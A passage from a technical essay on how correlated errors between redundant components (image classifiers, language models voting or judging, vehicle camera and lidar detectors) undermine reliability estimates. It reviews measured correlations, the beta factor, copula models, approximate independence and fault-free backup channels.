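In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an attacker changes the operational profile. If the attacker could send only the hard inputs from the first example, both programs would fail together on 25% of inputs instead of 0.25%. Their errors would nevertheless be uncorrelated, because those inputs are all equally hard. A correlation measured on ordinary demands is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under attack. Using different sensors helps against only some attacks. A sticker on a traffic sign changes the camera image and leaves the lidar's distances almost unchanged, but a large board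 in front of a pedestrian hides the person from both.

Label errors also distort the measurement of joint failures. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 1% of images, independently, and 1% of the test labels are wrong. On nearly all of the mislabelled images, both classifiers answer correctly but are scored as wrong. The measured error correlation is then about 0.5, although the true one is zero. As components improve, label errors account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

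### Three measures of failing together

Studies of shared errors measure different things, and the right measure depends on how the system combines its components.

The error correlation used so far measures only whether two components fail on the same demand. It is the right measure for the vehicle's detectors because the vehicle risks a collision whenever both miss the pedestrian.

For questions with several possible answers, a second measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters for a majority vote because two wrong models can outvote a correct one only if they agree. It is separate from the error correlation, since two models may fail on exactly the same questions but always give different wrong answers.

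The third measure, which applies to numerical answers, is the correlation between the components' errors, taking into account both size and direction. Averaging the components' outputs does not cancel errors in the same direction, such as two overestimates of a distance.

### Image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation between image classifiers. They trained pairs of small networks on two tasks, recognising handwritten letters and sorting small photographs into ten classes. The networks in each pair had either the same or different training images, designs and methods for setting the initial weights, which made eight combinations, each trained ten times.

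Changing the design or the initial weights had almost no effect on the correlation. This was a weak test of different designs, since one network was the other with an extra layer. Separate training images reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 for photographs, but the networks also became less accurate. The table compares pairs of networks that had everything in common with pairs that had nothing in common. Its last two columns follow from the correlations and average accuracies.

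| Task and networks | Error correlation | Failure rate of each network | Both fail | Both fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, everything shared | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, nothing shared | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, everything shared | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 8% |
| Photographs, nothing shared | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 11% |

Training the networks on separate data made their failures less correlated but also made each network less accurate. As a result, the rate of joint failure stayed the same for letters and rose for photographs. The drop in accuracy is hard to explain. Gottschalk and colleagues say that every network trained on half of the available data, in which case sharing images should not have affected the accuracy of a single network. If the networks with separate data saw fewer images, the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing.

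They also tried to train networks to fail independently, by adding a penalty when one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. When the system added the two networks' probabilities together, a mild penalty raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%, with an error correlation of about 0.5. Stronger penalties lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

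With five networks, the strongest penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, while the worst network's accuracy dropped to 39%. At least one of these five was right on 93% of letters, compared with 96% for five networks trained separately. All five separately trained networks were wrong on about one letter in 25, compared with about one in 170,000 if they had failed independently.

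Giving the networks different information worked better. In another experiment, each of five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. Each network was right on 70% to 82% of digits. All five failed on about 3% of digits, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors were independent. Different views only crudely imitate different sensors. Camera and lidar differ more than two views of the same digit, so their errors may be less correlated, but the experiment did not test this.

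### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind for language models, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

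Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If unrelated models chose the three wrong answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, they would agree 54% of the time. Much of the 60% could therefore come from tempting wrong answers rather than from a connection between the models.

Some pairs clearly share more than that. A Llama model and a version of it that can also read images chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that a Google model and one from the company Writer are related, but those two chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who picked them for diversity would have had almost none.

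Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8 on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models.

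The finding about accuracy is a reason to doubt that better models will make voting safer. It may arise partly because good models get the easy questions right and err mostly on those with a tempting wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because two accurate models would both choose the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Shared wrong answers also affect evaluation. Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, in place of the correct ones. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. The measured accuracy of a model is

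P(both right) + P(both wrong with the same answer)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 55%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both err, the judge marks another 9% of the model's answers as correct, for a total of 64%. If each instead chose at random from three wrong answers, the judge would add only 5%, and the total would be 60%, which happens to match the model's true accuracy.

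*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions, and the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is an average over pairs of models. For example, if three models are wrong and two of them choose the same option, two thirds of the failing models share an answer, but only one of the three pairs does.

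A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That holds for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote was a clear improvement on a model picked at random. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of 15 models of average accuracy would be right on about 98% of questions. The vote's shortfall from that figure is clearer evidence of correlated errors than its shortfall from the best model.

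### Correlated errors in numbers

Numerical answers allow a closer look at where the shared error comes from. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 freely available models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly. The main set had 529 questions, and each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of 2, and split each error into three parts:

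error = the model's average bias + a part specific to the question + random variation between answers

For the typical model, the part specific to the question made up 91% of the variance. The random variation in answers to the same question was uncorrelated, as it should be when answers are independent. Eckhardt and Lee's model has the same structure, in which answers are independent on each question but strongly dependent across questions.

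Averaging can remove only the random part. With a correlation of 0.906 between answers from the same model, 30 answers are worth

30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them would be worth about 1.7. Combining five models of similar accuracy did reduce the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no combination was better than the most accurate model. Letting the models discuss their answers reduced their disagreement by 93% and left the question-specific error as it was. Agreement after a debate is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is right.

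In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Each forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like one forecaster.

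The 0.77 correlation does not support this on its own, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. If yes and no were equally likely, two programs that ignored the question and independently picked random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that ended in yes and questions that ended in no. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

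### Shared data or shared difficulty

Engineers want to know which cause dominates because the remedies differ. If two components share errors because of their training data, new data should help. If the inputs lack the information needed, the system needs another sensor or has to avoid the situation.

We cannot answer this question with Eckhardt and Lee's model, because θ depends on the population. If every team trains on the same images, θ is high for an encounter with a wheelchair because of those images, and it would be low in a population with better data.

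The experiments with image classifiers come closest to separating the two. Networks with no training images in common still had correlations of 0.58 and 0.65, so shared examples explain only part of the dependence. But both halves of the training data came from the same collection, so they had the same kinds of image and probably the same kinds of labelling mistake. Networks trained on data from different sources might share fewer errors.

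Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to hold difficulty constant. They sorted the test images into eight groups by how evenly the two networks spread their probabilities over the classes, assuming that a wider spread means a harder image. If this captured difficulty completely, the correlation within each group would be zero. In the group with the widest spread, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.45, depending on the task and the training data, so difficulty explains a good part of the dependence there. In the group with the narrowest spread, where both networks were confident, it was close to 1, so if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Wrong test labels would produce this pattern, but so would a confident mistake that both networks had learned.

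Belonging to the same family seems to explain fairly little about why language models fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. In the legal test, models of similar ability gave similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Shared data could still be the main cause, because different developers train on much of the same web text. Spiro lists this overlap, similar methods of training on human feedback, and similar architectures as possible reasons for the shared forecasting errors, but leaves open which of them matters.

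Some shared failures come from problems with the test questions. Among the ten hardest legal questions, two referred to a document that the models did not receive, and one depended on a ruling from after their training. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and found possible errors in 5.5% of questions. Leaving those questions out changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause there.

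Engineers can test their own system more directly by retraining one component on data from a different source, labeled by different annotators, and counting joint failures on the same test cases before and after. If both components still fail on the same cases, the engineers should inspect those cases by hand, correct any wrong labels, and check whether a person could find the right answer from the same inputs. More training data will not fix a failure if the inputs lack the necessary information, such as when nobody can see the pedestrian in the camera image.

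## Estimating system reliability when failures are correlated

Once engineers have a value for the error correlation r, they can correct an estimate that assumed independence. For two components with the same failure probability p, the joint-failure formula becomes

P(both fail) = r·p(1 − p) + p²

When p is small, this is close to r·p + p². The second term is the probability of joint failure if the components fail independently, and the first term is larger when r exceeds p. For components that fail on one demand in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint failure rate expected under independence, and a correlation of 0.1 multiplies it by about 100.

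Correlation also limits what better components can achieve. If failures are independent, halving p divides the rate of joint failure by four. If r stays the same and is well above p, halving p only halves that rate. A second component reduces failures by a factor of about 1/(r + p), so with a correlation of 0.01 the reduction is never more than a hundredfold, however good the components are.

### The vehicle with correlated misses

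The table uses failure probabilities of 0.3% for the camera detector, 0.5% for the lidar detector and 0.2% for the planner. It assumes that the planner fails independently of the detectors.

| Error correlation r | Joint misses per million encounters | Chance that the lidar misses if the camera has missed | Vehicle's failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.20% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 1.8% | 0.21% |
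| 0.1 | 400 | 13% | 0.24% |
| 0.6 | 2,300 | 78% | 0.43% |
| 0.77 (the maximum) | 3,000 | 100% | 0.50% |

A correlation of 0.6 is close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for image classifiers trained on separate data. The failures of a camera and a lidar may be much less correlated.

When the detectors' failures are weakly correlated, the planner causes most of the vehicle's failures, so the correlation has little effect on the overall failure rate. At r = 0.6, however, the detectors cause more than half of the vehicle's failures, and the earlier advice to spend the testing budget on the planner no longer holds.

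Engineers who are unsure about r should use its average value rather than its most likely one, because the joint-failure probability is linear in r. If they are 90% sure that the misses are independent but give a 10% chance to r = 0.1, the average is 0.01, and the expected number of joint misses is more than triple what it would be under independence.

Subjective logic's co-multiplication has no input for r. Averaging fusion doesn't help either, because it combines overlapping evidence about a single component. The engineers can instead run both detectors on the same encounters, count how often at least one reports the pedestrian, and form a single opinion from those counts.

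### Bounds that hold for any dependence

Some limits need no assumption about correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

For components in series, the probability that at least one fails is no less than the largest of their failure probabilities and no more than their sum. The vehicle's failure probability is therefore between 0.2% and 0.5%, even if the planner's failures also depend on the detectors'. The upper limit is the same as for a vehicle with no lidar, only a camera and a planner.

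The same reasoning works with confidence bounds. The tests gave 95% upper bounds of 0.63% for the camera and 0.6% for the planner. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the engineers can be at least 90% confident that the vehicle fails on no more than 1.23% of encounters. If that failure rate is acceptable, they don't need to estimate r.

For the three language models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, the majority vote fails on at most 15%. A failed vote requires at least two wrong answers, and the models together average 0.3 wrong answers per question. The failure rate could be as low as zero, so these bounds alone don't determine whether the vote is better than a single model.

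### How much test data redundancy saves

Developers hope redundancy will make testing affordable as well as improve safety. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labeled camera frames it would take to show that an automated car's perception is safe enough. In their best case, they assume that human drivers in Germany cause one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, that the car must be ten times safer, and that perception may account for half of the acceptable risk. Perception may then cause at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres.

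| What the developers test, at 95% confidence | Frames | Labeling cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole perception system | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 trillion euros |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million | 40 million euros |
| Two subsystems with r = 0.01 | 37 billion | 29 billion euros |

The first row applies the zero-failure bound to 5 billion kilometres, which gives 15 billion kilometres of test driving at one frame every ten metres. In the second row, each subsystem may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres, because the square of that rate meets the target. Each must be tested for about 260,000 kilometres without a failure. This distance is based on a slightly higher confidence for each test, so that both results hold together with 95% confidence.

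With a correlation of 0.01, the system's failure probability is about a hundredth of each subsystem's. Each subsystem must then fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres, and the amount of testing needed rises about 700-fold.

Adding a third subsystem helps if the correlations are low. Applying Gottschalk and colleagues' method consistently gives about 2.1 million frames for three independent subsystems and 6.1 billion if the relevant correlations are 0.01. They report 1.5 million and 5.0 billion, apparently because they left out one adjustment for multiple tests and used the wrong value for another.

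These figures also depend on the choice of demand, which here is one kilometre. Multiplying the failure probabilities per frame instead would reduce the 52 million frames to about 5 million, because it assumes that two failures within the same kilometre rarely happen in the same ten metres. This is unreasonable for a fault that lasts longer than ten metres, such as a camera blinded by low sun. A demand should be at least as long as a typical failure.

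### Why a low correlation is expensive to prove

The savings require evidence that r is low. For two subsystems with failure probability p, r has to be about as small as p, the point at which correlation doubles the rate of joint failure. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N demands has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. Showing that r is below p therefore takes about

N = z²/p²

demands, where z depends on the required confidence. But p² is the failure probability that the whole system is allowed, so N is about as large as in a direct test, which needs 3/p² demands.

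Gottschalk and colleagues use 2.706 for z² at 95% confidence. This is the one-sided value, although their formula is for a two-sided interval, where z² would be 3.84. The one-sided value is enough here because only positive correlation makes the system less safe. With either value, developers need between 1.3 and 2 trillion frames.

If two subsystems each fail once in 71,000 kilometres and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same kilometre about once in 5 billion kilometres. To find out whether joint failures are twice as common as that, testers would have to drive far enough to see some, and redundancy was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary.

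Less ambitious claims are practical to test. Suppose the vehicle's engineers want to show that r is no higher than about 0.1, which means at most 400 joint misses per million encounters. If they know each detector's own failure probability, they need about 7,500 encounters with both detectors running and no joint miss. To show that r is no higher than 0.01, they need about 56,000 such encounters without a joint miss, and even independent detectors would have a 57% chance of at least one joint miss in that many.

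Small joint tests don't lower the upper bound on the joint miss rate. If the camera had also run during the lidar's 200 encounters and there had been no joint miss, the upper bound from that test would be 1.5%. The camera's own record already gives a bound of 0.63%, because every joint miss is also a camera miss.

### The beta factor

When they can't measure the dependence well enough, engineers use a model to put a number on it. The safety standard IEC 61508 describes one for hardware. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures with a cause that also disables its redundant partner. The remaining failures count as independent, so for two equal components

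P(both fail) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

When p is small, β is almost equal to r. The inputs are p and β, and engineers usually get β from records of past failures or from a checklist of design features such as physical separation and the use of different technologies. Checklists typically give values of β of a few percent. Applying a β of 5% to the camera's failure probability gives about 160 joint misses per million encounters.

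Failure records give at best a rough estimate of β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause. If 5 of 100 recorded failures had a shared cause, the 95% range for β is about 2% to 11%. Collecting 100 camera misses would take over 30,000 encounters.

A checklist designed for hardware covers causes such as heat, moisture and power supplies, but not training data or labels. The correlations of around 0.6 between image classifiers are far above a few percent.

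β also changes as a component improves. Suppose 10 failures in every 100,000 demands include one with a shared cause, so β is 10%. If developers remove half of the other nine, β rises to 18%, although the shared cause is no more frequent than before. An engineer who keeps using 10% would underestimate joint failures by almost half. With three or more components, the simplest version of the model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. A third component then hardly helps, even if it works on a different principle.

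### A shared latent factor

Votes among language models need a model that can handle many components with different error rates. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, a way of linking yes-or-no events through hidden bell-curve variables. In its simplest form, every question has a hidden difficulty U that all models share, and each model j adds its own variation ξⱼ:

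Zⱼ = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξⱼ

U and every ξⱼ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model j answers incorrectly when Zⱼ falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the model's error rate. The latent correlation ρ determines how much of the variation the models share. The idea is close to Eckhardt and Lee's, except that the copula assumes a particular distribution of difficulty.

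If the models are not all equally related, each pair gets its own ρ. The analyst sets it to match how often the two models were wrong together. This requires an error rate for each model and a joint error rate for each pair, or 66 joint rates for 12 models.

The latent correlation ρ differs from the error correlation r. If ρ is 0.5, r is about 0.25 for two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, and only 0.09 for the vehicle's two detectors. Using ρ in place of r would greatly overstate the number of joint failures.

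For the three-model service, a ρ of 0.5 gives a failed vote on 6.6% of questions, compared with 2.8% under independence and 10% for a single model. Adding more models helps only up to a point. Turkmen and colleagues prove that with equal error rates ε and equal correlations, the error of even the best way to combine the answers approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. In this example the limit is 3.5%, however many models vote.

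The copula also estimates how often all three components fail together, which pairwise correlations alone don't determine. With error rates of 10% and r = 0.5 for each pair, it narrows the probability of a failed vote from the earlier range of 5.5% to 14.5% down to 8.6%. This figure depends on the assumed bell curve, so it needs to be checked against real triple failures.

Turkmen and colleagues made such a check with 12 language models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. The average latent correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to an r of about 0.35 for models that are wrong on a quarter of questions. When they simulated errors from the fitted copula, the counts of how many models were wrong at once were close to the real counts. This supports the copula for frequent errors, though the comparison used the same questions as the fit.

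For rare failures, the copula can greatly underestimate how often components fail together. Under the copula with ρ = 0.5 and error rates of 10%, a second model is wrong on 32% of the questions that the first gets wrong. With the same ρ, the lidar misses only 12% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, and this share approaches zero as failures become rarer. But when a power supply shared by both detectors fails, it always disables both, however rare such failures are. Engineers should therefore not apply a ρ estimated from a test with many errors to a system with few.

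### Approximate independence

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its validation argument on a weaker condition than independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls two failures "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ c·p₁·p₂

In the argument, three subsystems each decide whether a situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Each of the three possible pairs does so with probability at most cp², so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3cp², whatever the chance that all three fail together. The same limit applies to reporting "ghosts", or dangers that don't exist, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6cp².

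The target is one serious mistake in 10⁹ hours. The paper concludes that developers can test each subsystem separately on about 10⁵ examples, instead of testing the whole system on about 10⁹. The following table shows a check of this conclusion using the zero-failure bound.

| Assumption | Highest allowed failure probability of each subsystem, per hour | Hours without failure, per subsystem |
|---|---|---|
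| c = 1 (no more joint failures than under independence) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 |
| c = 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 730,000 |
| r = 0.01 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |

Allowing for c = 10 only triples the amount of testing, but it is a strict assumption for subsystems this reliable. Because c is approximately 1 + r/p, c = 10 requires the error correlation r to be below 0.00004. If r stays at 0.01 while developers make the subsystems more reliable, c keeps growing and most of the reduction in testing disappears.

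Measurements on weak components can't show how large c is for reliable ones, because c can't exceed 1/p. The letter classifiers that shared nothing failed together about six times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but each failed on 10% of letters, so c could not have been above 10. With the same correlation of 0.58, components with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would have a c of about 58,000.

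The 2017 paper bases its case for a small c on the physics of the sensors and gives no measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but according to the paper, the camera is likely to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, which count as different mistakes. These differences are a good reason to expect less correlation than between two cameras, but they don't justify expecting a correlation below 0.00004. The argument also leaves out shared causes of error, such as annotators who overlook the same people in both sets of training data.

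Mobileye's website makes the stronger assumption that its camera subsystem and its radar-lidar subsystem fail independently. Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. According to its page *True Redundancy*, validating each subsystem takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges the sensor data early. But 30,000 hours without a failure show only that a subsystem fails less than about once in 10,000 hours. At that rate, both subsystems would fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent, but about once in a million hours if the failures had a correlation of 0.01.

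*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for the same design on the grounds that both subsystems would have to fail at the same time. The chance of this depends on how long failures last. A camera that stays blind for an hour gives the other subsystem far more time to fail than one that misses a single image.

Architecture studies sometimes use the formula for independent parallel components to combine scores that are not probabilities. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) give each sensor a score q between 0 and 1 for its contribution to a capability, and combine the scores as 1 − ∏(1 − q). They state that this is not a probability model and that common causes need separate treatment. A combined score of 0.999 therefore does not mean a failure probability of one in 1,000.

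### A channel that may be free of faults

Another approach avoids estimating a correlation between two fallible components. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel A and a much simpler channel B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, but the hardwired backup was simple enough that this claim might be plausible.

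Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B always works.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B. A failure of A on one particular demand does not change its probability.

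The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A·p_B. With two fallible channels, the third step doesn't work, because some demands are hard for both.

This independence holds for known values of p_A and p_B, but assessors only have beliefs about them, and these may be linked. If A fails in a test, for example, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such doubts in one number, C, the probability that a common fault defeats both channels completely. The bound becomes

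C + (1 − C)·P_A·P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average values for the two probabilities if there is no such common fault. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻². The result is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C.

The three inputs need different evidence. Random testing can support values of P_A down to about 10⁻⁴. For P_B, assessors would rely on the simplicity of the design and on mathematical proofs that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that no one has experience assessing such probabilities. Assessors estimate C mostly by judgement. In the UK nuclear industry, they may not claim less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, and Littlewood and Rushby adopt this value for C. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, so C would account for almost the entire result.

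C has to cover failures like the one in 2005, when an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks that supplied them were empty, while other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used the one that seemed healthier, but that computer could not send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed, so wrongly classifying one computer as healthy disabled both the fuel control and the warning.

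Later papers relax some of the assumptions. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* does not require beliefs about the two channels to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability small enough to be practically zero.

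*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It pairs the machine-learned part of an automated vehicle with a verified safety layer and assumes that this layer never produces faults within its verified domain, which amounts to setting p_B to zero. The safety layer may use some learned outputs, such as lane detection, but only if their faults are independent of faults in the function it protects.

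In the running example, neither detector could be the perfect channel, because both are learned. But the planner could have a perfect channel as a backup, such as a short program that orders a stop whenever a detector reports a pedestrian within braking distance. With P_B = 1% and C = 10⁻⁵, the bound for planning failures would fall from 0.2% to 0.003%. The vehicle's failure rate would then depend almost entirely on the detectors' correlation, and would be about 0.008% of encounters if r is 0.01 and 0.24% if r is 0.6.

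The backup can order a stop when none is needed, and an emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash. If a test reveals a single fault in the backup, that disproves the claim that it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would replace the whole channel.

### Measured gains from diversity

When Gottschalk and colleagues combined the answers of the five networks that saw digits from different angles, the group was right on 89% of digits, compared with 82% for the best single network. Five networks that all saw the same images of letters reached 92%, up from 91% for one. The second group started with fewer errors, but combining its answers removed only about a tenth of them, compared with more than a third for the networks with different views.

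Training the five views to fail on different digits lowered their average correlation further, from 0.25 to 0.15, but made most of the networks so inaccurate that the group did worse. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even without this loss of accuracy, the lowest correlations they measured would reduce the required test data by at most a factor of ten.

Buyers can choose which language models to combine. The method of Turkmen and colleagues starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical questions, a group of five chosen this way was wrong on 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On a general-knowledge test, a group of six chosen this way was wrong on 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

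These gains are small but cost nothing extra per question. Four of the five most accurate medical models were from OpenAI, and their latent correlations with each other were about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.4 to 0.5 between families. By contrast, Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear effect of family on estimation questions, so a buyer should measure the correlations on the task in question.

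Choosing models mainly for low overlap did worse. A rule that penalised similar answers soon added two models with accuracies of only 66% and 67%, and its medical error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. All 13 models together were wrong on 17.1% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with about 15% for the best single model. One reason is that 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns of yes-or-no answers, and the method had only 8,000 questions for learning what each pattern meant.

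A vehicle can also avoid the conditions in which its components fail together. In the earlier example, two detectors each fail on 1% of encounters in clear weather and 30% in fog, and 10% of encounters occur in fog. If the vehicle stays parked in fog, each detector's failure probability falls from 3.9% to 1%, while joint failures fall from 0.9% to 0.01%. The full benefit requires the vehicle to recognise fog reliably. If it fails to detect fog one time in 20, joint failures fall only to 0.06%.
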